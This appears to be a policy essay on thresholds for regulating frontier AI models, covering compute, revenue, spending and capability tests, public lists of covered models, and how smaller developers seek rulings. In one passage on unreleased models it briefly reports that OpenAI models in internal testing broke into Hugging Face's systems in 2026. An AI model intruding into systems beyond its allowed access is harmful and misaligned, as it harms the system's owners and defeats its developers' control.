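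That changed around September 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Developers found ways to put much more compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Outsiders rarely know how many attempts the model made or how long they were, so even someone who knew N and D exactly may not be able to tell whether a model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose pre-training took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If post-training added 1%, the model would stay below the threshold, but if it added 50%, the total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the model would be above it.

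Hardware figures are also less informative for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. When Epoch AI converts chip-hours into compute, it assumes that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training but 5–20% in reinforcement learning. The highest plausible estimate is therefore about 2.3 times the lowest for pre-training and four times the lowest for reinforcement learning.

Post-training also makes compute a worse guide to ability. Epoch roughly estimates that new post-training methods let a developer get the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. It thinks OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. A compute threshold between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5.

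Epoch AI expected this to be temporary, since developers would eventually run out of easy gains from post-training and go back to larger runs. In a summary of its main findings, Epoch estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. The largest known training run in that summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have released many stronger models since then, so this record probably reflects their limited disclosure as much as the size of their runs.

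### How to stay below a compute threshold

None of these thresholds counts inference, the compute a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, suggests that repeated attempts and longer reasoning might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP match the performance that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training. It draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe three other ways to keep a strong model below a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an already trained model.

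Coverage is harder to determine for distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a large "parent" model. The Commission lets developers leave the parent's compute out of the student's total. A company could use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a parent, keep it in-house, and release a capable student with a counted total of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the guidelines also treat all of a developer's later work on a large pre-training run as part of the same model, partly because of distillation. Under that reading the student might be covered, so two careful outsiders with perfect information could disagree.

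When a company fine-tunes somebody else's model, the rule is easier to apply but also easier to exploit. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company that modifies another's model in the EU takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the model in the worked example, that would be 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) puts typical fine-tuning at less than 1% of pre-training compute, which is under 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP for this model. Someone could therefore train the model to hack while staying far below the threshold.

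The FRONTIER Act might give a different result because it adds the compute used in the original training run to the compute used in any later fine-tuning. A start-up that lightly fine-tuned a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations could arguably count as a frontier developer, though its small size would exempt it from the main duties.

### Revenue

Revenue is measured in dollars, and auditors have long checked it. A publicly traded company publishes its accounts, so outsiders can usually apply a revenue test to it exactly. Outsiders learn a private company's revenue from leaks and announcements, which often give an annual rate based on one good month. SB 53 instead uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A company whose monthly revenue grew steadily from $20 million in January to $60 million in December could truthfully announce an annual rate of $720 million, but it would have earned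 about $480 million over the year, below the law's $500 million threshold.

A developer could avoid a revenue test by putting its model in a separate company with few sales, so the state laws and the FRONTIER Act also count the revenue of affiliates, meaning companies under the same control. The federal bill's definition of affiliates needs work because, as introduced, it mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it might not cover a subsidiary that the parent owns directly.

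Outsiders can use revenue to judge how easily a company can bear the cost of regulation, but it reveals very little about the company's models. A laboratory that had raised $5 billion from investors, trained an extremely capable model and sold nothing would not be a large frontier developer under SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Most companies with a real product would exceed the FRONTIER Act's revenue floor of $50 million over three years.

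### Development spending

Coverage under the FRONTIER Act also depends on how much a company spent on AI development. The total includes training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, whether the company books the cost at once or spreads it over several years. Scott Franklin, one of the sponsors, said that tying coverage to research and development would limit the bill to a "handful of companies" (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

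A spending threshold is harder to avoid than a compute threshold in one respect, because it counts experiments as well as the final run. Epoch thinks that GPT-5 probably took more total compute to develop than GPT-4.5, including experiments, even though its final run was smaller. A spending test would have captured that increase. The FRONTIER Act loses much of this advantage because its spending test applies only to companies that have also passed 10²⁶ operations.

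Spending on AI development is harder for outsiders to check than revenue, because companies need not report it as a separate item. Companies also use the same chips to develop models and to serve customers. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on chips over three years. If it uses 30% of the chips' time for development, it has spent $900 million on development and is below the threshold. At 40%, it has spent $1.2 billion and is above it. The bill has no formula for dividing the cost, and the company's own engineers might disagree about the share.

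This hardly matters for the biggest developers. Epoch's figures, based on press reports, put OpenAI's research and development compute at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025, which together exceed the $10 billion line. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, though that includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch has also begun to estimate how five leading developers divide their chips between research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). The uncertain cases will be companies near $1 billion, which attract less attention from analysts.

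### Users and downloads

Developers have logs showing how many people use a model, while outsiders have only surveys, web traffic data and company announcements. How a user is defined matters as much as the data. A model might have 6 million users on its developer's website and another 6 million through other companies' apps. Whether it passes the 10 million threshold in H.R. 8094 depends on whether the second group counts and how many people are in both groups.

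Outsiders can check downloads more easily, because Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, shows a download count for each one. That count misses copies downloaded from other sites and includes automated downloads. But people can only download models that are open in some sense, and H.R. 8094 exempts "fully open-source" models without fully defining the term. The download trigger would therefore apply to models with public weights but some restriction on their use or some missing component. Regulators would have to specify which restrictions or missing components disqualify a model from the exemption before outsiders could check whether the trigger applies to it.

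The European Commission presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A freely downloadable model could reach 50,000 businesses without meeting this threshold if nobody keeps a register of its users.

User numbers are a sensible measure for harms that grow with an audience, such as bad medical advice, but a poor guide to the risk of hacking. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected organisations, so the model would probably have met neither the user trigger nor the download trigger, yet the government thought it dangerous enough to restrict.

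### Measured capability

Developers already use capability thresholds to govern themselves. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a framework in which stronger capabilities trigger stronger safeguards, while regulators have used compute as a proxy for capability.

Anyone with access to a model can measure what it does. In June, Anthropic could test whether other companies' models reproduced the exploit that had worried officials, and any rival with accounts on the same services could repeat the test. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an index of hacking ability that compares models from many developers. In October 2026, the best open-weight model on it, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored as high as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. If the government had published a threshold on an index like this, outsiders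 could have seen which models exceeded it.

Outsiders could not check a model's coverage before release, when only the developer and the government's testers have the model. Their check would come weeks or months later, and it could show that officials had made a mistake but could not prevent it.

The size of the error is hard to state in general because a score depends on how the tester runs the test. A model may fail a task on its first attempt and succeed on its fiftieth, or fail with a bare prompt and succeed with better tools. Safeguards also affect scores, so a tester who ran the same hacking tasks on Fable 5 and on the less guarded Mythos 5 could have got very different results. A usable capability criterion would have to specify the number of attempts, the tools and which safeguards are active.

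A high benchmark score may not show how well a model does real work. In November 2026 Epoch gave six leading models real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its general capability index. This is a reason to be careful about inferring real-world danger directly from benchmark scores, though a model that falls short of that standard can still do harm.

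A developer can lower a model's score by training it to refuse the kinds of tasks in the test or to do them badly. If the weights are public, others may be able to undo that training cheaply.

### Official judgement

Some criteria leave the decision to officials. When the Commission considers whether a model below the compute line has equivalent capabilities or impact, it must take account of the seven factors in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

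- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the data set
- training compute, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, with the presumption at 10,000 business users
- the number of registered end-users

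An outsider can find several of these facts for an open-weight model and some of them for a closed one. But the Annex doesn't specify how much each fact counts, and it gives a number only for business users. An outsider therefore can't tell whether a model with few parameters, excellent benchmark scores and 3,000 business customers is covered. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that autonomy or tool use can be decisive, but it doesn't specify how much autonomy is enough.

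Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the whole category has this problem. He says the EU's lawmakers did not know what risks these models posed and used "systemic risk" as a name for their uncertainty. The result is an open-ended category that gives developers little guidance in advance. H.R. 8094's trigger for high-risk performance would have the same weakness until regulators put a number on it, and the leaked terms of the American framework also have it.

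Nobody can estimate how often officials would disagree about such cases until there are enough decisions to compare. The main advantage of judgement as a backstop is that it gives developers no fixed threshold to stay just below when they design a model. They can still lobby, however, and large companies are better placed to do so than small ones.

### Criteria that are easy to check and criteria that track danger

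Regulators would like a criterion that outsiders can check and that picks out the dangerous models, but the available ones tend to do only one of these. Revenue is easy to check for listed companies but is almost useless as a measure of danger. A good test of hacking ability comes closest to measuring what officials worry about, but it requires access to the model and many choices about method. Compute falls between revenue and hacking tests on both counts.

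The researcher Sara Hooker has made the best-known case against compute thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her description of the relationship between compute and risk as "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and her conclusion that fixed thresholds are likely to fail. The history of GPT-5 supports her description of the relationship. A government that wants to know whether a model can break into a power station would do better to test for that ability directly.

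A developer knows roughly how much compute it will use before training starts, so a compute threshold lets it plan for whether its model will be covered. Capability tests don't allow this, because a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but still considers it the most suitable basis at present for deciding which models count as general-purpose.

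A rough public compute threshold is good enough for deciding who has to notify the government or submit a model for testing. Mistakes in that decision do fairly little harm, since a developer that didn't need testing loses some time and money. Mistakes about holding a model back from the public do much more harm, so that decision should depend on a capability threshold, with published rules for how testers reach a score. A government may have to keep the test questions secret, but it can publish the kind of ability it measures and the score at which restrictions begin.

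This arrangement would still miss a small model distilled or fine-tuned to be good at hacking. A power to require testing of such a model would close that gap. It would be less worrying than a general power to designate models, because the capability threshold would still determine whether the model was covered.

### Updating thresholds in public

When training compute grows fivefold a year, the largest training runs go from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about 17 months. In 2025, Epoch AI projected that around 30 notable models (range 10 to 80) would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030.

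The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed procedure for keeping thresholds up to date. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending at least every two years. The department would have to publish each decision and the basis for it on its website, even if it left the thresholds unchanged. To change a threshold, it would have to follow the ordinary federal process of publishing a draft and taking comments. The change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication, and it would apply only to duties that arose afterwards.

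Most of this would suit an outsider very well. Anyone could look up the threshold in force on a given date, read why it was there and object before it changed. (The introduced text does refer to the thresholds by letter although it numbers its definitions, so readers have to count along the alphabet to find the right one.)

The Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds, however. This protects smaller developers, since the regulator can't lower a threshold to cover them, and it fits the expectation that training runs will keep growing. But the bill also tells the Under Secretary to set each threshold so that it covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which reduce the compute needed for a given ability each year. If dangerous hacking skills took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 and 10²⁵ in 2028, the right response would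 be to lower the compute threshold or use another criterion, and only Congress could do either.

At the recent rate of growth, the frontier would advance by a factor of 25 in the two years between reviews, and by a factor of about 56 before a new threshold could take effect.

The EU gave the Commission more freedom. Article 51 lets it raise or lower the compute threshold and add benchmarks, but sets no timetable. The threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP dates from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, and Epoch estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that models above the threshold have high-impact capabilities, which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. GPT-4 is now far below that standard, so the threshold has become a poor indicator of those capabilities.

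An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026 and ranked the criteria for systemic risk lower, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the threshold, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months.

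## Public lists of covered models

Outsiders can compare their own estimates of training compute with a published list of covered models, but a mismatch doesn't prove that officials made a mistake. Suppose an outsider estimates that eight models exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP but finds only five of them on the list. One missing model may have used less compute than the outsider estimated, another may never have been reported to the government, and the third may be missing because its developer persuaded officials that it poses no serious risk. If the list gives only names, the outsider can't tell which explanation applies to which model.

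*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU wrongly leaves out ESM3, a family of protein-design models. According to the paper, ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier, and its developer should carry the AI Act's heavier duties. But those duties apply only to general-purpose models, which the Commission's guidelines identify by their ability to generate language or to turn text into images or video. ESM3 works with protein sequences, structures and functions, so the paper concludes that the Act does not meaningfully regulate it at present.

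Their figure of 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters, looks wrong. With their count of 771 billion training tokens, the formula 6ND (6 × parameters × tokens) gives only about 6.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the higher figure probably belongs to the version with 98 billion parameters. The guidelines' criteria also include training compute above 10²³ FLOP, and the small version, the only one that anybody can download, would probably fall short of that threshold too.

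If the EU published a list without ESM3, these researchers still wouldn't know whether the Commission agreed with their reading of the law or had never looked at the model. They would need a record of the models that officials examined and decided not to cover.

### How a model gets onto the EU's list

Article 52 of the AI Act sets out the procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52* page gives the text with amendments made up to July 2026.

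1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the criterion for high-impact capabilities (which the law presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP), or of learning that it will meet it. The developer has to include the information that demonstrates this.
2. With its notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.
3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument.
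4. The Commission may also designate a model, using the factors in Annex XIII. It can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel, and it can designate a model that a developer should have notified but didn't.
5. A developer whose model the Commission has designated may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new, detailed and objective reasons. If the Commission refuses, the developer must wait another six months before it asks again.
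6. Under Article 52(6), the Commission must make sure that a list of models with systemic risk is public and up to date, while respecting trade secrets and other confidential business information.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its next training run will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It has until 15 March to notify the Commission, and it argues that the model will be much weaker than the best ones available. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if the Commission accepts this argument, the heavier duties stop applying on the day the developer is told. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. A developer that stops complying while it waits therefore takes a risk, and Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision.

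Under Article 52, developers can request a reassessment if the Commission designated their model, but not if the model was covered because of its compute. Such a model might be far behind the frontier two years later, but its developer can present the argument in step 2 only with the original notice. If the list showed how each model came to be covered, outsiders could see how many old models had stayed on it for this reason.

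Article 52(6) doesn't specify what the list must contain beyond the models, so the Commission could satisfy the wording by publishing only their names. The paragraph also doesn't require the Commission to name the models excluded in step 3, which are the ones a rival would most want to ask about.

### The missing EU list

The Commission does not appear to have published its list or publicly explained its absence. The duty to publish has applied since August 2025, but in early December 2026 the official page for Article 52 linked to the guidelines and to no list. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, which describes what would change when enforcement began in August 2026, doesn't mention a list either.

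The list may be missing simply because Article 52(6) sets no deadline and the Commission has been late with other documents under the Act. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, records that the code of practice for general-purpose models came out in July 2025, two months after its deadline. Final guidance on reporting serious incidents was due in August 2025 and had still not appeared by late May 2026. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply, so an early list might have had large gaps.

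But officials probably have a working list already. The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, writes that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. He is a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, so he is well placed to know what the requests contained. Someone had to decide which developers would get the additional questions, though that classification may have been provisional or may have followed the developers' own notices.

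The Commission wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 others but did not publish the full list, according to *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on a Chinese business site. In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission also declined to comment on which model versions were available in the EU, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), which cites the German technology site heise.

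Without official lists, outsiders have to decide for themselves which models are covered. The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, tried to find out which developers had published the summaries of training data that the Act requires. The count of missing summaries in its report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), depends on the group's own judgement of which models needed one. AIAL found a summary for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and could not tell whether OpenAI had failed to publish a required summary or was treating Sol as a version of Luna.

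The list in Article 52(6) would not have answered every question of this kind, because it covers only models with systemic risk, while the duty to publish a summary also applies to other general-purpose models. But AIAL thought both Luna and Sol posed systemic risk. If so, both should be on the list, and their entries could show whether the Commission considered them one model or two.

Even a complete list would depend heavily on what developers tell the Commission. In November 2026, several civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results, according to the summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Publishing the list would help a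 little, because rivals and researchers would notice some of the models that developers had failed to declare.

### Systemically important banks

Banking regulators have published a similar list since 2011. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), through which central banks, finance ministries and regulators coordinate, names the banks whose failure could damage the world's financial system. These banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) announced a year ahead that the next list would be published in November 2026, and the FSB published it on 25 November.

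The Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors, designed the scoring method. It uses 13 indicators in five equally weighted categories: size, links to other financial institutions, cross-border activity, complexity, and how hard it would be for other banks to take over a bank's services. For each indicator, the supervisors divide the bank's amount by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. They express the share in basis points, or hundredths of a percent, so a 2% share scores 200.

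Take a bank with 2% of every indicator. It scores 200 in all five categories:

(200 + 200 + 200 + 200 + 200) / 5 = 200

A bank with a score of 200 is on the list, because the threshold is 130. The Bank for International Settlements, which hosts the Basel Committee, publishes the bands that determine how much extra capital a bank must hold. A score of 200 falls in the lowest band, from 130 to 229, so the bank must hold extra capital worth 1% of its risk-weighted assets.

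The largest bank doesn't always get the highest score. Suppose a domestic lender has 4% of the sample's total size but only 0.5% of the total in each of the other four categories. Its score is (400 + 50 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 5 = 120, so it stays off the list, although it is twice as big as the first bank. Anyone can repeat this arithmetic to see why the lender isn't listed.

Outsiders can do the same with real banks. The Basel Committee (2025) published the totals for each indicator and the individual banks' figures on the day the FSB released its 2025 list. The figures cover all the banks in the sample, including those that scored below 130, so an outsider who suspects that officials spared a favoured bank can calculate its score. According to the BIS, banks sometimes submit final data after publishing their own figures, but the differences have typically been too small to move a bank to another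 band.

Supervisors can depart from the formula. Since 2022, they have calculated a second score for banks based in the EU's banking union. This score treats business between the union's member countries as domestic, which can put a bank in a lower band. An outsider who applied only the standard formula to a French bank might therefore get the wrong band and suspect favouritism, even though the supervisors had followed a published exception.

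The FSB's 2026 list of global systemically important banks had the same 29 banks as the previous one, but two changed bands. 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026) reports that BNP Paribas moved up from the second band to the third and Japan's MUFG moved down from the second to the first. The FSB attributed such moves mainly to changes in the banks' business, with the complexity indicators having the largest effect. BNP Paribas' extra capital requirement rises from 1.5% to 2%. That is a large sum for a bank of its size, so its rivals and shareholders have good reason to check the score.

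Copying this for AI would be hard at present because AI developers often keep their compute secret, while large banks already publish most of the inputs. A government could still adopt two parts of the system fairly easily, by publishing each new list in a fixed month and releasing some information about the models that just missed the threshold.

### Very large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act puts stricter duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The European Commission designates these services and lists them on a public page. On 6 November 2026, the page listed 28 current services, including TikTok, Wikipedia and Google Maps. Each entry gives the company, the service, the date of designation and usually a user count. It also includes a dated history of investigations, commitments and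 fines, often with links to the decisions.

This list is much closer than the bank list to the one Article 52(6) requires, because the Commission maintains it and relies on numbers that companies report about themselves. The Commission added ChatGPT (as a search engine), Reddit and Roblox on 31 August 2026. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission relied on user figures the three companies had declared.

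The Commission doesn't have to accept a company's figure. For Pornhub, it lists "above 45" million and notes that it determined this itself. Platforms below the 45 million threshold generally have to publish their user numbers too, so a rival can look for a service that has passed it but isn't on the list. Near the threshold, whether a platform is covered depends on how its users are counted. LinkedIn's entry lists 45.2 million logged-in users and, separately, 132.5 million visits by people who weren't logged in.

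Zalando, a German online shop that sells its own goods and hosts other sellers, argued in court that only people exposed to the other sellers' offers should count as users of its platform. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in September 2025. It held that the Commission could count all of Zalando's roughly 83 million users because Zalando couldn't separate the people exposed to those offers from the rest. Zalando's current entry has two figures, 74.5 million for retail and 26.8 million for third-party content. The counting method matters to the company because the first figure is above the threshold and the second is well below it.

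Amazon challenged the criterion itself, arguing that the strict duties for marketplaces above 45 million users violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to run a business. It lost in the same court in November 2025. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether the Commission had counted its compute correctly, or whether compute is a lawful basis for the duties. The public can follow a dispute about the count only if the list entry contains the number and the counting method.

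The platform list still marks the designation decision as "not yet available" for eight of the 28 services. The decisions for Pornhub and XVideos were still unavailable almost three years after the Commission designated them in December 2023. Readers can find out that these services are covered, when they were designated and roughly why, but they can't read the full reasoning. An AI list could easily develop the same problem, especially for models that officials designate by judgement, where the reasoning matters most.

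### China's registry

China keeps a list of generative AI services, and a service must be on it before opening to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must go through a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, published a national list of 117 registered services in April 2024, and the total reached 302 by the end of that year. Each entry gives the model, the company and its location, and the registration date.

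Apps must also display the name and registration number of the model they use. Users can look up the number to check whether the model is registered. This is more practical than any check in the EU's system.

The registry only records permissions, however, so outsiders can't use it to check whether the regulator is fair. It doesn't include the companies that applied and failed, those still waiting, or the reasons for any decision. If two start-ups filed similar models on the same day and one waited a year longer, the public would see two entries with different dates. Nobody could tell whether the company that waited longer had a worse model, incomplete paperwork or fewer connections. The criterion doesn't help much either, since almost any popular chatbot could influence public opinion.

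### Objections to publishing a list

A list could expose models that developers have not announced. This is a serious worry in the EU, where a developer may have to notify the Commission before a training run ends. If the Commission published each notice as it arrived, rivals would learn who was training a large model and roughly when to expect it.

The obvious remedy is to delay the entry until release, which the government would then have to define. It would be better to list a model as soon as anyone outside the developer and the government gets access to it, because by then its existence is hard to keep secret. A list that waited for general release would have named GPT-5.6 only on the day the restriction ended, almost two weeks after selected companies got access.

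Delay is a problem when the danger comes from an unreleased model. A legal commentator writing in 虎嗅网 points out that the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. Yet the OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, in the summer of 2026 were still in internal testing. A list of released models would leave out such models.

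Publishing counts can fill part of this gap. Suppose the Commission reports that it received 14 notices in a year. It listed nine of the models, accepted two as exceptions and is still considering two, and one developer abandoned its model. If an outsider finds 14 models on the market above the threshold, the notices can account for at most 13 of them, because one notice was for the abandoned model. Either a developer failed to notify the Commission, or one of the outsider's estimates is too high. The Commission would have named only the nine listed models. Very small counts can still give away a developer's identity, because a single unreleased model in one month may point to the only company known to be training one. Yearly figures would mostly avoid this.

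Another objection is that a list would show thieves which models to steal. It would tell them very little about the best-known models, since developers advertise what these models can do and Epoch AI already ranks models by hacking skill. Open-weight models don't need to be stolen because anyone can download them. The objection is stronger for an obscure model, such as one that a small company has trained for biology and keeps on poorly protected servers. If the government announced that this model was dangerous, it could attract people who had never heard of it. Officials could delay listing such a model for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, while the company secures the weights. Without a deadline, the exception could keep a model off the list indefinitely.

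Some regulators list developers but not their models. In August 2025 the Commission published a list of the companies that had signed its voluntary code of practice (IDPC, *European Commission publishes full list of AI companies*, 2025). Listing only developers protects unannounced models quite well. It also suits a law such as California's SB 53, under which the full duties depend partly on a company's revenue. But a company like Anthropic sells several models of very different strength, so outsiders can't tell from its name which models meet a compute threshold. A list of developers alone probably wouldn't comply with Article 52(6), which refers to a list of models.

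Customers might also mistake a list for a seal of quality. They would be partly right in China, where a registered service has passed an assessment. The mistake would also be easy to make in the United States, since Lutnick spoke of approving Fable 5. A hospital that found the model on a list headed "reviewed models" could reasonably think officials had vouched for it.

Bank regulators face a stronger version of this problem. The FSB's list officially identifies banks whose failure would be a disaster, so investors may conclude that a government would rescue them. That expectation encourages risk-taking, which economists call moral hazard, and the FSB's original 2011 policies were meant to reduce it. The extra capital that listed banks must hold counteracts the advantage of an expected rescue and makes being listed less attractive.

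Careful wording would probably do the most to keep a list of AI models from being read as an endorsement. A title such as "models subject to additional duties" does not imply that the models are safe. It also helps to show enforcement history next to each name, as the European Commission does for platforms. AliExpress's entry includes a €550 million fine from July 2026, which makes the entry hard to use as an advertisement.

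These objections justify delays and omissions in particular cases, but they are not a reason to publish no list at all, as in the American review, especially when the models are already on sale.

### What an entry should contain

The table describes a useful entry and fills it in for an invented model under the EU's rules.

| Field | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, version and the variants that the entry covers | Heron 4, including Heron 4 Mini |
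| Developer | The company responsible in law, and its parent | Heron Labs Ireland, owned by Heron Inc. |
| Criterion met | The legal route, with the measured value or a range | Designated under Annex XIII; compute between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Dates | Notice, decision and first publication of the entry | No notice; designated 3 February 2027; listed 10 February 2027 |
| Status | Whether the model is covered, and any pending challenge | Covered; reassessment requested 5 August 2027 |
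| Reasons | A short explanation and a link to the decision, without trade secrets | Hacking tests and use of tools; decision attached |
| Removal | Date and reason, with the old entry kept | None |

The model field needs the most care. For example, a reader of an entry for Fable 5 should be able to tell whether it also applies to Mythos 5. Platform regulators have faced the same problem. Lacourt (2026), in *European Commission designates Whatsapp as a VLOP under the DSA*, explains that the Commission designated WhatsApp because of Channels, a feature for broadcasting to large audiences. Private messages are not covered, so the name "WhatsApp" alone would mislead.

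A range will often be enough for the criterion. A developer may fairly claim that its exact training compute is a trade secret, but it loses little if rivals learn that the figure is between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The range lets outsiders check that the model is above the threshold, which they can't do if the entry only cites Article 51.

Separate dates for notice and decision let outsiders measure delay and ask why, for example, one developer's models typically wait two weeks while another's wait four months. The status field should also distinguish a model that the Commission has confirmed from one whose developer is still arguing for an exception. When the Commission accepts such an argument for a model already on the market, it should also publish an entry with the status "not covered" and a few sentences of reasons. Article 52 doesn't require this, but it would answer the question that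 the researchers who studied ESM3 couldn't resolve.

Officials should leave a model on the page after they remove it from coverage. The Commission kept its entry for Stripchat, a pornography site, after ending the site's designation in May 2025 because it had fewer than 45 million users. The entry includes that date, the fact that the stricter duties lapsed four months later, and preliminary findings from March 2026. Without the entry, a reader who came across those findings would have trouble working out why the site was ever listed.

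## How smaller developers ask for a ruling, a review or early access

A public list shows a small developer how officials treated other companies' models. To find out how they will treat its own unreleased model, it has to ask. Take a start-up of 30 people that fine-tunes language models to find bugs in banking software. It might ask the government for:

- a ruling on whether its model is covered, so that it can plan its launch
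- a voluntary review, even if the model probably isn't covered, because banks like to know that somebody independent has tested it
- early access, as a trusted partner, to a restricted model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic

Executive Order 14409 provides for rulings and for trusted partners, but it mentions reviews only for covered models. It doesn't provide a form or an address for any of these requests, or set a deadline for replying to them. The framework may include all three, but it is unpublished, so smaller developers can't check.

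### A ruling on coverage

The law firm Latham & Watkins expects developers of models with significant hacking capabilities to need a ruling because the benchmarks are classified (*President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

The start-up would have trouble deciding where to write. In August, 高 reported that the National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and the Commerce Secretary were leading the work together, and that the White House had put no single department or official in charge.

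The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, would be a natural contact because it already tests models for the government. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its staff were informally reporting to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An applicant might therefore not know whether the centre or the White House office would decide its case.

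Most small developers can guess that their models aren't covered. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, cites people familiar with the framework who expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought even Meta and SpaceX might fall outside it. But the order's criterion is hacking ability, and the framework defines a covered model only vaguely, so a software security start-up that trains its models to find flaws that hackers exploit can't assume it is exempt.

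### A review of a model that may not be covered

The order doesn't forbid officials from testing models it doesn't cover, and CAISI had a separate arrangement for testing before the order. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI to evaluate their models before release, according to Business Today's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give early access of next-gen AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. The start-up could presumably ask for one too, but it would have to negotiate, and CAISI has no known duty to reply.

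A smaller developer might still want to seek a review. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, particularly if somebody raised safety concerns after the release. Anthropic had other models to sell when it lost Fable 5, but a company with one product would have had no income.

Developers of open-weight models also didn't know whether they could submit a model or what would happen if they did, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. The leaked exemption could mean that they don't have to submit their models or that officials won't accept them.

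The exemption may also depend on a model's capabilities. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that open-weight models could face review later if their capabilities jump. A developer would need to know before release whether its new model improves enough to require review.

A review could be expensive even if the government charges nothing. Nolan notes that, under the leaked terms, a developer's own staff might have limited access to the model for up to 30 days. A large lab can move its engineers to another project, but a start-up may not have one. If the start-up spends $600,000 a month and has $6 million in the bank, a month of waiting uses a tenth of its money.

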